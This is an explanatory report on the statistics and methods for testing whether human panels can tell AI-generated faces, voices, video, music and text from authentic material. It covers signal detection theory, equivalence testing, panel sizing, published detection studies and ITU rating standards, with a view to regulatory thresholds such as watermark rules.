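Signal detection theory separately measures how well raters can tell fake clips from authentic ones and how readily they say "fake". It assumes that each clip seems fake to the rater to some degree, and that these impressions form two bell curves, one for authentic clips and one for generated clips, with the generated curve usually centred higher on the scale. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. At a d′ of zero, the curves coincide and the rater can only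 guess.

The rater also needs a criterion, a level of fakeness above which they say "fake". A suspicious rater sets a lower criterion than a trusting one, but this doesn't move the bell curves.

Two percentages from a yes/no test are enough to calculate both quantities. The hit rate H is the share of fakes that raters call fake, and the false alarm rate F is the share of authentic clips that they call fake. Then

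d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A negative c means a tendency to say "fake", and a positive c a tendency to say "real". *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments* has a worked example about sentences that does just as well for clips. If raters say "fake" to 20 of 25 fakes and to 10 of 25 authentic clips, then z(H) is 0.842, z(F) is −0.253 and d′ is 1.095. By the second formula, c is about −0.29, so these raters are slightly suspicious.

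In forced choice the rater compares two impressions and picks the clip with the stronger one. The difference between the impressions averages d′ and has a standard deviation of √2, because both clips contribute variation. This gives the formula

proportion correct = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the reverse of z and turns a position on the bell curve back into a percentage. A score of 75% correct therefore means a d′ of about 0.95 (0.674 × 1.414).

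Now imagine three panels that all have this sensitivity and differ only in how suspicious they are. The theory predicts these results, if half the clips are fake:

| Panel | Fakes called fake | Authentic clips called fake | Correct, yes/no | Correct, forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious (c = −0.5) | 84% | 51% | 66% | 75% |
| Neutral (c = 0) | 68% | 32% | 68% | 75% |
| Trusting (c = +0.5) | 49% | 16% | 66% | 75% |

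Suppose a rule requires watermarks from any generator whose fakes pass as real at least half the time. A trusting panel might accept 51% of a generator's fakes as real, so the rule would apply. A suspicious panel might accept only 16% of the same fakes, so the generator would be exempt, even though both panels are equally able to tell fakes from real material. A newspaper story about a deepfake fraud on the morning of the test might be enough to make a trusting panel suspicious.

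Rater bias distorts overall accuracy too, though less than it distorts the share of fakes that pass. If half the clips are fake, raters who call every clip fake score 50%, the same as raters who are guessing. Bias towards either answer pushes accuracy towards 50% and makes a generator seem more convincing than it is.

Counting only the fakes that a judge catches can hide a bias toward answering "fake". Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, gave 19 models the portraits that 1,667 adults had judged in an earlier study. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 96% of the fakes and GPT-5.6 Sol about 87%, but Opus also called 68% of the real photographs fake, while Sol did so with fewer than 2%. Claude Fable 5 distinguished real from fake better than adults in their twenties did (a d′ of 3.41 against 2.33), but it was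 so biased toward answering "fake" that its accuracy, weighted equally between real and fake, was 88.6%, almost the same as theirs.

The people in that study were nearly neutral on average at every age, but they had practised with feedback beforehand, and bias can differ with the set-up. It would therefore be a mistake for a regulator to rely on this result and ignore bias in human raters.

Zhou and colleagues told raters that half the images were fake. The raters still called about 60% of all images real when the fakes came from the best generator of small face images.

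Training can also shift the criterion. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) describes a session that showed analysts 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones. Such a session might teach people to spot fakes or just to answer "AI" more often, and either way they would catch more fakes afterwards. The researchers therefore calculated d′ and c before and after the training, since only a rise in d′ means the analysts had become better at telling real images from AI-generated ones.

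### Comparing scores from different tests

Raters with the same sensitivity can score very differently in different tests. At a sensitivity (d′) of 0.95, they get 75% right in two-alternative forced choice but only about 41% in a triangle test, where guessing gives 33%. *Statistical methodology for sensory discrimination tests and its implementation in sensR* (Christensen, 2023) attributes this to the strategy each test allows. In forced choice, the rater picks whichever of two clips looks more fake. A triangle test requires the rater to judge which two of three clips are most alike, and two authentic clips may differ more from each other than one of them does from the fake.

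This matters if a regulator wants to express its rule as a share of the public. Food scientists often report the "proportion of discriminators", which ASTM International's *ASTM E1885-18* (2018) defines as the share of the population that can distinguish two products. The usual way to estimate it is to correct the score for guessing:

proportion of discriminators = (proportion correct − guess rate) / (1 − guess rate)

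For the same clips and raters, this gives 50% in the two-clip test and about 12% in the triangle test. A rule that covered generators whose fakes "no more than a quarter of people can detect" would therefore cover this generator under the triangle test but not under the two-clip test. A rule stated as a d′, or as a score in one named test, is safer. ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Estimating Thurstonian Discriminal Distances* (2003) explains how to calculate d′ and its confidence interval from all the tests described here.

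The conversion assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide and that the impressions from the two clips vary independently. The invented results in the previous section break the second assumption. Strangers who saw single clips had a d′ of about 0.03, but they picked the fake 82% of the time when it was shown next to real footage of the same person, which corresponds to a d′ of 1.29. Seeing the real person gave them information that no single clip contained. So a regulator can't use the formula to work out from a side-by-side test how viewers would do with single clips.

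### Why "not significant" doesn't mean "indistinguishable"

Suppose a laboratory shows raters 20 pairs of clips, and they pick the fake 12 times. Guessing would produce 12 or more correct answers about 25% of the time, so the result is not significantly above chance. But it does not show that people could not tell the difference.

But the test could hardly have found one. At the usual 5% level, it takes 15 correct answers out of 20 to beat chance. If raters could really spot the fake 70% of the time, they would fall short of 15 in 58% of such tests. And the 95% confidence interval for 12 out of 20 runs from 36% to 81%, which includes both pure guessing and quite good detection. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes this as a common error among researchers, who conclude that an effect is absent because a test did not find it. (Perz's letter about lamps comes close to it, in citing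 a study where more strongly modulated light "did not significantly increase" complaints such as headaches.)

The error lets the laboratory influence the result by choosing the size of the panel. The smaller the panel, the more systems will be classed as indistinguishable. With only four pairs of clips, every system would be, because even a perfect score happens by luck one time in sixteen, which is too often to rule out chance at the usual 5 percent level.

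An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof by starting from the assumption that people can tell the difference by at least a stated margin. Researchers reject that assumption only if the data contradict it. The margin is necessary because, as *Making 'null effects' informative* explains, no statistical procedure can confirm that a difference is exactly zero without testing the entire population. A test can show that the difference is too small to matter, but someone has to decide how small that is. In research on back pain, for example, a common margin is 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre pain scale, because that is where patients begin to say they feel "slightly better" instead of "equal".

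For the watermark rule, the regulator might define clips as indistinguishable if raters pick the fake less than 55% of the time in forced choice. To show this, the laboratory needs a score so low that raters with a true accuracy of 55% or more would rarely produce it. With 20 judgments, that means 6 or fewer correct answers, and raters who are purely guessing score that low only 6% of the time. A small panel can therefore almost never show that a system is indistinguishable.

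An equivalence test normally has a lower limit too, here perhaps 45%. Raters who picked the fake only 30% of the time would be telling the clips apart but usually mistaking the fake for the real one. If the law means "indistinguishable" literally, it doesn't cover a generator with this result. If the law is meant to prevent deception, the regulator should test only the upper limit, because it would make no sense to exempt a generator whose fakes look more real than genuine clips.

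Zhou and colleagues provide an example of a successful test. They gave 30 raters unlimited time to judge 50 real faces and 50 from the best generator of small faces. The raters were wrong 50.7% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.2% to 53.1%. The interval for their accuracy was therefore 46.9% to 51.8%, entirely below 55%. The raters were probably better at spotting fakes than the public, because they had to classify at least 65% of real images and 65% of fake images correctly in a qualifying round. But the faces were only 64 pixels wide. When the same kind of generator produced faces 1,024 pixels wide, raters were wrong only 27.6% of the time.

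### How many judgments it takes

The size of the panel follows from four numbers. Say that the limit is 55% and that raters are in truth guessing, so their real accuracy is 50%. The regulator accepts a 5% risk of wrongly declaring a system indistinguishable when accuracy is really 55%. It also wants 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of reaching the right conclusion about a system that really is indistinguishable. The standard approximation for a one-sided test is

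n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 857

The value 1.645 comes from the 5% risk and 1.282 from the 90% power. The 0.25 is the variance of a right-or-wrong answer when the chance of being right is 50%, and 0.05 is the gap between 50% and 55%. With 857 judgments, the system counts as indistinguishable if raters get no more than about 52.2% right.

The figure of 857 assumes that the judgments are independent. In practice each rater judges several pairs, and a skilled rater tends to be right repeatedly, so a second answer from the same person adds less information than an answer from somebody new. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the number of judgments by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgments per rater and ρ is the correlation between judgments by the same rater. With 20 judgments each and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, so the panel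 needs about 1,670 judgments, or 84 raters.

The margin has far more influence on the size than anything else, because halving it quadruples the number of judgments:

| Accuracy must be below | Equivalent d′ | Independent judgments | Judgments at 20 per rater | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.36 | 215 | about 420 | 21 |
| 55% | 0.18 | 857 | about 1,670 | 84 |
| 52.5% | 0.09 | about 3,430 | about 6,680 | 334 |

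Even the larger panels are affordable for still images. Zhou and colleagues paid about two cents per judgment in 2019. At that rate, 1,680 judgments would cost about 34 dollars, excluding the cost of recruiting and screening raters. Video would cost more because it takes longer to watch, and a conversation with a synthetic voice takes longer still.

Asking each rater for more judgments is a poor way to save on recruitment. IEA 4E's *Lighting and Health Researching Threshold Limits and TWINKLE* (2026) describes a flicker experiment in which each participant views about 200 stimuli within an hour, with a short break after every 20. If each rater judged 200 video clips, the design effect would rise to 10.95. The panel would shrink only from 84 raters to 47, but the total number of judgments would rise from about 1,670 to nearly 9,400.

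All these figures depend on assumptions that a regulator should write down before the test. The correlation of 0.05 is a guess until a pilot study measures it. Suppose that one rater in ten always spots the fake and the other nine always guess. The panel's average accuracy would be 55%, but the correlation would be about 0.09, and the panel would need 117 raters under the same formula.

The calculation also assumes that people's true accuracy is 50%. If it is 52%, which is still well inside the limit, a panel designed for 857 independent judgments has about a 54% chance of finding the system indistinguishable. A regulator that wants to identify such systems reliably needs a bigger panel or a wider margin. It must also fix the number of judgments in advance, because a laboratory that keeps checking the score and stops when it is low enough will declare distinguishable systems indistinguishable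 more than 5% of the time.

The result also depends on which clips the raters see. If all 84 raters see the same 20 pairs, a different 20 from the same generator might give a different result, and adding raters doesn't fix this. The laboratory has to draw many clips from the system and spread them across the panel, as Zhou and colleagues did with images, sampling from 5,000 for each generator.

Finally, the raters have to be paying attention. Careless answers make a difference harder to detect, so anyone trying to find one has a reason to keep the raters alert. In an equivalence test, the same carelessness makes a finding of equivalence more likely. If raters can spot the fake 58% of the time but half of them click at random, the panel's accuracy drops to 54%, which is under the limit. The regulator can guard against this by including some pairs with an obvious fake and deciding beforehand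 how many a rater may miss before the laboratory discards that rater's answers.

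## What panels find when they judge synthetic faces, voices and video

In *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024) pooled 56 papers that tested whether people can tell real media from generated media. The 86,155 participants were right 55.5% of the time on average. The preprint, *As good as chance*, gives averages of 52% for text, 53% for images, 57% for video and 62% for audio.

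The preprint's title overstates its findings. The 95% confidence interval for the overall figure runs from 49% to 62%, which is consistent with either guessing or a modest ability to spot fakes. For audio, it runs from 38% to 83%. The average also combines many generators and kinds of test, and newer studies suggest that it describes few of them well. In studies from 2025 and 2026, people did little better than guessing with some cloned voices, but they were right 89% of the time with faces from one image generator. Even these results are becoming outdated, because the generators tested are from 2025 or earlier.

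### Faces

*Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports a study in which more than 1,660 people aged 20 to 69 each judged 20 portraits as real or AI. The fakes came from ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. Average accuracy was 85.2%, and it was lower for the ChatGPT-4o portraits (80.4%) than for those from Imagen 3 (88.9%).

*From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found that faces from newer generators tended to be easier to detect. The study assigned each of 524 people to one of five generators. Three were generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older design in which one network learns to make images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Participants judged ten single faces as real or fake, and picked the real face from each of ten pairs. The table combines scores from the study's two groups of participants before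 any training. The last column gives the pair scores that signal detection theory predicts from the single-face scores, assuming raters have no bias.

| Generator | Single image | Pair | Pair, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 (GAN, 2020) | 57% | 62% | 60% |
| StyleGAN3 (GAN, 2021) | 65% | 67% | 71% |
| GRAM-HD (GAN, 2023) | 72% | 79% | 79% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | 89% | 95% | 96% |
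| GPT-5 (2025) | 78% | 85% | 87% |

The oldest generator was the hardest to detect. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the kind of flaw each generator leaves. Faces from Stable Diffusion and GPT-5 often look too polished, which people notice at a glance, whereas the GANs mostly leave small local errors such as mismatched earrings. The scores for pairs are close to the prediction, so a real photograph of someone else seems to have helped only as much as a second impression should, though footage of the same person could help far more.

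Choosing difficult images can bring accuracy down to near chance. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people judged images from a set of 120 "difficult cases", in which the fakes were carefully selected Midjourney images, and were right 54% of the time. The generator and photographs also differed from Kim and Kim's, so selection may explain only part of the gap between 54% and 85%.

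Viewing conditions also matter. Kim and Kim's participants did 3.65 percentage points better on computers than on phones, but they chose their own devices, so the two groups may have been different kinds of people. Guo and colleagues found a pattern in the skin of StyleGAN3 faces that is hard to see at normal size but obvious under magnification. Shrinking or compressing an image could presumably hide such a flaw.

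The effect of viewing time is less clear. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) had 172 people aged 18 to 30 judge twenty real faces and twenty generated by Adobe Firefly, each shown for 2.75 seconds. Accuracy was 65.5%. Ivory and colleagues suggest that longer viewing might not improve accuracy much, but they didn't test the same faces at a longer exposure.

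### Voices

The same 172 people did much worse with voices. They heard 20 real speakers and clones of 20 others, made with a tool from ElevenLabs, and could play each recording only once. They were right 54.0% of the time, which is significantly better than guessing but corresponds to a d′ of only 0.20, compared with 0.85 for faces.

Panel results depend at least as much on the question judges are asked as on the quality of the clone. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports that listeners correctly identified a voice as AI-generated about 60% of the time. When asked whether a clone and a real recording came from the same person, they said yes about 80% of the time. A regulator worried about telephone fraud would care more about the second result, because the caller has to sound like a particular person, such as the victim's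 daughter or colleague.

Neither result shows whether a clone would fool someone who knows the speaker well. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* used unfamiliar voices and warns that friends and partners may be harder to fool because they have a detailed and robust memory of the real voice.

Listeners' judgments of a voice can also depend on the other recordings in the session. Ivory and colleagues cite a finding by Lavan and colleagues that real voices seemed less real to listeners alongside good clones than alongside more artificial synthetic speech. If a regulator tests several companies' systems together, one company's score may therefore depend partly on its competitors' systems.

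### Video, with and without sound

In the largest of these video studies, *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed each of 973 American adults 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, half real and half generated by Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. The researchers had screened the generated clips for realism. Participants were right 62.5% of the time (a d′ of 0.66), with almost no bias towards either answer.

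Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, also removed the sound, and let their 87 participants replay the clips as often as they liked. Designers had made several candidates for each generated clip and kept the best. Participants recognised as AI 79% of the clips that LTX Video had animated from a still image, but only 43% of those that Veo 3 had made from a text description. They also mistook 36% of the real clips for AI, including about half of the real nature footage.

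The 43% accuracy on Veo 3 clips is below chance mostly because participants were reluctant to answer "AI". They called 57% of the Veo 3 clips real and 64% of the real clips real, which gives a d′ of about 0.18. Sarfraz and colleagues describe a general bias towards assuming that clips are AI-generated, but by their own figures fewer than half of all answers were "AI".

People did better in two studies with sound. *VideoASMR-Bench* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used close-up recordings of tapping, cutting and whispering, which some viewers find soothing. Raters were right 81% of the time with Veo 3.1-Fast and 87.5% on average across four generators, but there were only ten raters, and some were video-generation researchers. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (Chen and Goh, 2026), 195 people aged 21 to 40 watched short clips of public figures talking. They recognised 72% of the fakes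 and 79% of the real videos. Most said they used what they knew of the person or event as well as what they saw and heard. The studies differ in too many ways to show how much of the improvement is due to sound.

Sound didn't rescue raters when only part of a video was fake. Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro (2026), in *Beyond Seeing Is Believing*, took 96 clips from two existing collections. In the fakes someone had manipulated the voice, the picture or both. Ten people judged each clip. In one collection, individual raters missed 55% of the fakes, and a majority vote of the ten missed 72%. In the other, the figures were 37% and 44%. Voting did reduce false alarms on real clips, from 22.5% to 8%. A majority vote removes errors that raters make at random, but if most people overlook the same flaw it makes the panel's result worse than that of a typical rater. (Soprano and colleagues counted ties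 as "authentic", which also raised the number of missed fakes.)

### Music and text

Hearing an AI song alongside a human one helps listeners identify the AI song only if the two are similar. *Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) paired songs that users of the generator Suno had posted online with human recordings from before Suno existed. The 308 listeners correctly picked the AI song 53% of the time for random pairs within a few genres, no better than chance, and 66% of the time for pairs that sounded alike. Similar songs presumably have fewer irrelevant differences to distract the listener.

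These percentages exclude the 43% of answers in which listeners chose "both", "neither" or "I can't tell", even though each pair contained exactly one AI song. If those answers count as failures, the overall success rate falls from 60% to about 34%. *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music* (2025) found no standard listening test that would settle such scoring choices.

Most readers do little better than chance at telling AI-written text from human writing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 people judged self-presentations, like those in online profiles, with 50–52% accuracy. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), readers rated news articles by humans and by language models almost equally likely to be machine-written. Lecturers in a German study recognised 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human ones, according to *Is it Cake or is it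 AI?* (2026). In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people trying to tell human group discussions from AI imitations identified the human conversation 61% of the time.

Experienced users are an exception. *Beyond Detection* (2026) reports an experiment in which five people who regularly used language models for writing judged whether 300 non-fiction articles were written by humans or AI. Their majority verdict was wrong on one article. A regulator could therefore find that a model's text is indistinguishable from human writing when ordinary readers judge it, but easy to detect when experienced users do.

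### When fakes seem more real than real things

Some generated material passes as real more often than authentic material does, an effect researchers call hyperrealism. They have found it in faces generated by GANs. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* describes Miller and colleagues' explanation that these faces seem more average, more familiar and less memorable than real ones, and that people mistake these qualities for signs of a real person.

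Not every generator achieves hyperrealism. Participants in Ivory and colleagues' study called 74% of the real faces real, but only 43% of the Firefly ones. They called 56% of the real voices real, and 49% of the synthetic ones. *The role of prompt, voice, and personality factors* suggests that the setting may matter too, since calm synthetic voices might seem especially human when they read out mindfulness exercises.

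A rule that treats 50% accuracy as the mark of a perfect fake does not work here, because judges' accuracy can fall well below 50%. The last section's remedy, a test with only an upper limit on accuracy, still covers generators that produce hyperreal fakes.

Average accuracy can hide differences that raters notice, even when they compare faces in pairs. A generator's young faces might seem more real than photographs, so that raters correctly pick the fake in only 30% of pairs, while its old faces look wrong and raters pick the fake in 70%. With equal numbers of each, accuracy is exactly 50%, and the generator appears indistinguishable from reality although raters noticed a difference in both groups. This could easily happen, since Kim and Kim note that earlier research found hyperrealism particularly with White faces. A regulator should therefore report results separately for different kinds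 of face.

A score below 50% may also not last. If raters who pick the fake in 42% of pairs learned that the unusually smooth, regular face is usually the fake, they could reverse their choices and score 58%. The generator would then look much less capable, even though it hadn't changed.

### Differences between people, and what training does

In Kim and Kim's study, accuracy fell by 0.61 points per year of age on phones and 0.23 on computers, or about 18 and 7 points over thirty years. Guo and colleagues also found that people aged 18 to 24 did better than older groups. Long experience of playing music and knowledge of AI music both helped people judge songs.

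Ivory and colleagues found no significant link between people's scores for faces and for voices, so a regulator can't assume that raters who judge portraits well will also judge telephone calls well. Raters' confidence is also an unreliable guide to their accuracy. Higher confidence went with higher accuracy for portraits in Kim and Kim's study, but Ivory and colleagues found that for voices, people's confidence was slightly worse than chance at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones. Participants in Xue and colleagues' study overestimated their own percentile rank by about 13 points on average.

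Training usually helps, but by varying amounts. In Diel and colleagues' review, accuracy averaged 65% in studies that tried to improve it, for example with feedback or AI assistance. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, reported 62.2% for faces. Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025), in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, called the results of such efforts mixed, and *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites training that raised accuracy on text only to about 55%.

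Guo and colleagues' experiment suggests why the results vary. Some participants watched a five-minute video about flaws in faces from all five generators, while others watched a shorter video about only the generator they would be tested on. Both groups practised with explanations. On single GPT-5 faces, the specific training raised accuracy from 82% to 94%, while the general training made almost no difference. With Stable Diffusion, the general training lowered accuracy from 88% to 81%, perhaps because it taught people to look for flaws that those images seldom have. Five months later, 342 participants returned, and their accuracy had not declined significantly.

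A few minutes of instruction can thus change a generator's measured quality by 12 points. Long sessions can also reduce judges' accuracy. In *Can Humans Tell?*, accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 articles, then fell after about 30 as tired readers increasingly answered "fake".

### One model, two prompts

When judges converse with a system, the result also depends on the instructions that the tester gives it. In the three-party Turing test, an interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and must decide which is the person. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran this test in 2025 with five-minute conversations. They told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. *Who are you?* (2026) reports that interrogators took the model for the human in 73% of games with this prompt, but in only 36% with a plainer prompt that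 omitted the character.

If the threshold were 50%, GPT-4.5 would exceed it with one prompt and fall well short with the other. The higher result is also a case of hyperrealism, since interrogators chose the machine over a real person 73% of the time. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* quotes Jones as saying that models can show human tone, humour and fallibility "if given the right prompts".

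The test's format also matters. *Who are you?* describes a game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot, then guessed which it was. They were right 68% of the time overall and 60% of the time when their partner was a bot. These figures aren't directly comparable with Jones and Bergen's, because the players had no second partner to compare with.

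### From a set of samples to a system

A regulator has to draw a conclusion about a system from the few samples that raters saw. The 43% detection rate for Veo 3 comes from 522 judgments of only six clips. If the judgments were independent, the standard error would be about 2 points. But if detection rates vary between clips with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average over six randomly drawn clips has a standard error of about 8 points, however many people watch them. Designers picked these six clips rather than drawing them at random.

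If raters can't tell a system's hand-picked best clips from real footage, the system can make convincing video, but the result doesn't show how often it does. If raters easily spot even the best clips, ordinary ones are unlikely to fool them, assuming the best were chosen well. To estimate how often the system succeeds, the regulator needs clips drawn at random from a stated set of prompts, and the estimate applies only to prompts like those. Clips collected from the internet, such as Chen and Goh's, provide some evidence of how well people detect the fakes in circulation but very little about any particular system.

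If an equivalence test shows that raters can't spot a fake even with a warning, full picture quality, unlimited time and real footage of the same person to compare, somebody scrolling past the clip on a phone almost certainly can't spot it either. But if the raters do spot it, the person on the phone may still be fooled. All the detection tests described here told people to look for fakes, and Ivory and colleagues point out that such tests may underestimate how readily people accept synthetic material in daily life.

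The choice of prompt affects the results, as the choice of clips does. The 73% result shows that GPT-4.5 can pass as human in a five-minute chat, even though it scored only 36% with the plainer prompt. If Jones and Bergen had tried only that prompt, they might have concluded that the model lacked the ability. Before declaring a system below a threshold, a regulator therefore has to specify how many prompts the testers must try and how much time and skill they must put into them.

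## Rating quality on a scale, as broadcasters do

Real-or-fake tests are little help with systems that every listener recognises as artificial. One telephone voice may sound like a railway announcement and another like a slightly stiff receptionist, but listeners will call both synthetic. If a rule depends on how natural a voice sounds, raters have to grade its naturalness. The usual result is a mean opinion score, the average of a panel's ratings on a fixed scale, typically from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent).

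Television engineers have collected such grades under a common procedure since 1974. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, publishes the current version, *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (2023), usually known as BT.500. A broadcaster might use BT.500 to find out how far it can compress a football match before viewers object.

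### Running a session

The same picture can look better or worse depending on the room, so BT.500 specifies the viewing conditions. The laboratory setup has dim lighting and a screen within a set range of brightness. The home setup is brighter, but still slightly more demanding than a typical living room. For high-definition television, the optimal viewing distance is 3.2 times the height of the picture. Testers also turn off any image enhancement in the television, because it would affect viewers' grades.

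A panel needs at least 15 observers, and a laboratory that uses fewer should call its study "informal". The laboratory tests their eyesight and colour vision, and excludes anyone closely involved in developing the system. Fifteen people may be enough to find a fairly large difference, but the regulator in the earlier watermark example needed 84 to rule out a small one.

A session lasts half an hour at most. Observers use about the first five items to settle on what they mean by a 3 or a 4, and the laboratory discards those grades. The remaining items appear in random order, arranged so that the effects of tiredness even out between sessions. Some items can be repeated in a later session to check whether observers grade them the same way twice.

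The clips should be "critical but not unduly so", meaning that they strain the system but could still appear in an ordinary programme. A stadium full of confetti, for example, is harder to compress than a newsreader at a desk. Where content affects the results, the ITU recommends at least four clips, half of them definitely critical and half moderately so. Testers can allow for a clip's difficulty when they interpret the results, but they can't tell from easy clips how a system would perform on hard ones.

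BT.500 also describes how to estimate a system's everyday performance from a few clips. The laboratory estimates how often each level of difficulty occurs in real programmes, and has a panel grade the system at each level. Suppose that 70% of the requests people send to a video generator are easy, 25% are harder and 5% are very hard, and that the clips score 4.5, 3.5 and 2 respectively. The weighted average is about 4.1, but the regulator also learns that one request in twenty produces a poor clip. This method would help with the problem of hand-picked samples, provided someone knows what people ask for.

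The session should cover the full range of quality, because people grade each item partly by comparison with the others. If the tested systems are all similar, the laboratory can add anchors, which are samples of known quality that fix the meaning of the scale. It can tell the judges that these are the best and worst examples, or mix them in unlabeled.

### Ways of asking for a grade

BT.500 covers several methods, including these four:

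| Method | What the rater sees | What the rater records |
|---|---|---|
| Single stimulus | One clip | A grade from 5 (excellent) to 1 (bad) |
| Double-stimulus impairment scale | The original clip, then the processed version | A grade for the second, from 5 (imperceptible damage) to 1 (very annoying) |
| Double-stimulus continuous quality scale | The original and the processed version, without knowing which is which | A mark for each on a line from bad to excellent |
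| Comparison | Two clips | A grade from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better) |

Single-stimulus rating is closest to watching television at home, where viewers don't see the original for comparison. But the grades depend strongly on the order of the clips. One remedy is to show the whole set three times, discard the grades from the first round and average those from the other two, which takes about 45 seconds per clip instead of 23.

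The impairment scale distinguishes between noticing a flaw and being annoyed by it, which a legislator might confuse. A grade of 4 means "perceptible, but not annoying", so a rule against perceptible flaws would need a different limit from a rule against annoying ones.

With the continuous quality scale, the laboratory converts both marks to numbers from 0 to 100 and uses only the difference between them. The ITU says it is wrong to describe a result as "good" or "fair", even though those words are printed beside the line. It also tells laboratories to decide what they will accept before the test begins, because inexperienced users tend to misunderstand the numbers.

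Both double-stimulus methods need an original. With compression, the original is the clip before it was compressed. For a cloned voice, an original is fairly easy to get, since the real speaker can read the same sentences. A video generated from a text description has no original. A regulator could film real people acting out the description, but raters might then prefer one clip for its lighting or camera angle, and that preference would affect the difference in scores.

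### Hidden references and anchors in audio

For sound with obvious flaws, engineers use MUSHRA (multi-stimulus test with hidden reference and anchor), described in the ITU's *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015). The listener sees a row of sliders, one for each version of the same ten-second recording, and can switch between the versions. A separate button plays the original. The unlabelled versions include the outputs of up to nine systems under test, a second copy of the original, and two anchors. One anchor is the original without the frequencies above about 3.5 kilohertz, which makes it sound muffled, and the other keeps frequencies up to 7 kilohertz. The listener grades every version from 0 to 100.

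The laboratory also uses the hidden copies to test the listeners. Each listener must give at least one version 100, because the original is among them. The laboratory excludes anyone who gives the hidden original less than 90 on more than 15% of the recordings, or gives the better anchor more than 90 on more than 15% of them. But if over a quarter of listeners grade that anchor above 90 on the same recording, the recording may be at fault. An old recording, for instance, may have few high frequencies to lose. Checking listeners against the hidden copies is fairer than comparing them with one another, because someone who hears a flaw that the others miss can still pass.

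The anchors also help in interpreting negative results. The ITU does not accept a finding of no difference between systems unless the laboratory can show that the test was sensitive enough to detect one. If listeners can't tell the muffled anchor from the original, their failure to hear anything wrong with a cloned voice is very weak evidence of the clone's quality.

ITU warns against using additional anchors to line up scores from different tests. Listeners grade each version by comparison with everything else in the trial, so an anchor's own score can change from one test to the next. An anchor should also have the same kind of flaw as the systems under test. Muffled sound is a poor anchor for a cloned voice that stresses the wrong word, and an old speech synthesiser would probably be better.

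MUSHRA requires training and relies on experienced listeners, who give steadier results. In principle, though, the results are valid only for the listeners who took part. A regulator who wants to know how a voice sounds to the public can use MUSHRA's hidden original and anchors, but has to recruit listeners from the public instead.

### From grades to a mean and a margin

BT.500 requires a 95% confidence interval with every mean score. The margin on either side of the mean is

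margin = 1.96 × S / √N

where S is the standard deviation of the grades and N is the number of raters. Suppose a rule applies to any synthetic voice with a mean opinion score above 3.5, and 24 raters give one voice a mean of 3.6 with a standard deviation of 0.9. The margin is 1.96 × 0.9 / √24, or 0.36, so the interval runs from 3.24 to 3.96. The panel has not shown that the voice exceeds the limit. It has not shown that the voice is below the limit either. If the mean and standard deviation stayed the same, it would take 312 raters to raise the bottom of the interval above 3.5.

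This margin reflects only differences between raters, not the choice of sentences for the voice to read. The mean can also hide disagreement. If half the panel rates a voice 5 and the other half rates it 1, it gets the same 3.0 as a voice that everyone rates 3, or "fair".

### Removing an inconsistent observer

Some raters misunderstand the scale or stop paying attention. BT.500 has a rule for finding them in most of its methods. For each item, the laboratory marks a grade as outlying if it is at least two standard deviations from the panel's mean. (The limit is about 4.5 standard deviations if the grades are far from a normal distribution.) It removes a rater if two things are true:

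- more than 5% of the rater's grades are outlying;
- the outlying grades are fairly evenly split between too high and too low, so that the difference between the two counts is less than 30% of their total.

The screening rule is meant to exclude erratic raters, and it doesn't exclude harsh ones. If two people each grade 40 clips, the rule excludes one who gives two grades that are far too high and two that are far too low, but keeps one who gives four that are far too low. A harsh rater does little damage to a comparison between systems, because the harshness affects them all, but does lower a score that is judged against a fixed legal limit.

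ITU restricts the rule to small panels of non-experts, for example fewer than 20, and tells laboratories to apply it only once per experiment. Each removal narrows the spread of the remaining grades, which turns previously acceptable grades into outliers. For example, 15 raters might give a clip one 1, one 2, two 3s, six 4s and five 5s. The mean is 3.87 and the standard deviation 1.19, so the lower limit is 1.49 and only the 1 is an outlier. If that rater is erratic on other clips too and the laboratory removes them, the mean rises to 4.07, the standard deviation falls to 0.92 and the lower limit rises to 2.24, which makes the 2 an outlier. Removing that rater as well would raise the mean to 4.23. A laboratory that kept removing raters could turn a divided panel into a unanimous one. ITU also requires laboratories to publish the scores from before and after any removal, so a company or a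 court can see whether the removal changed the verdict.

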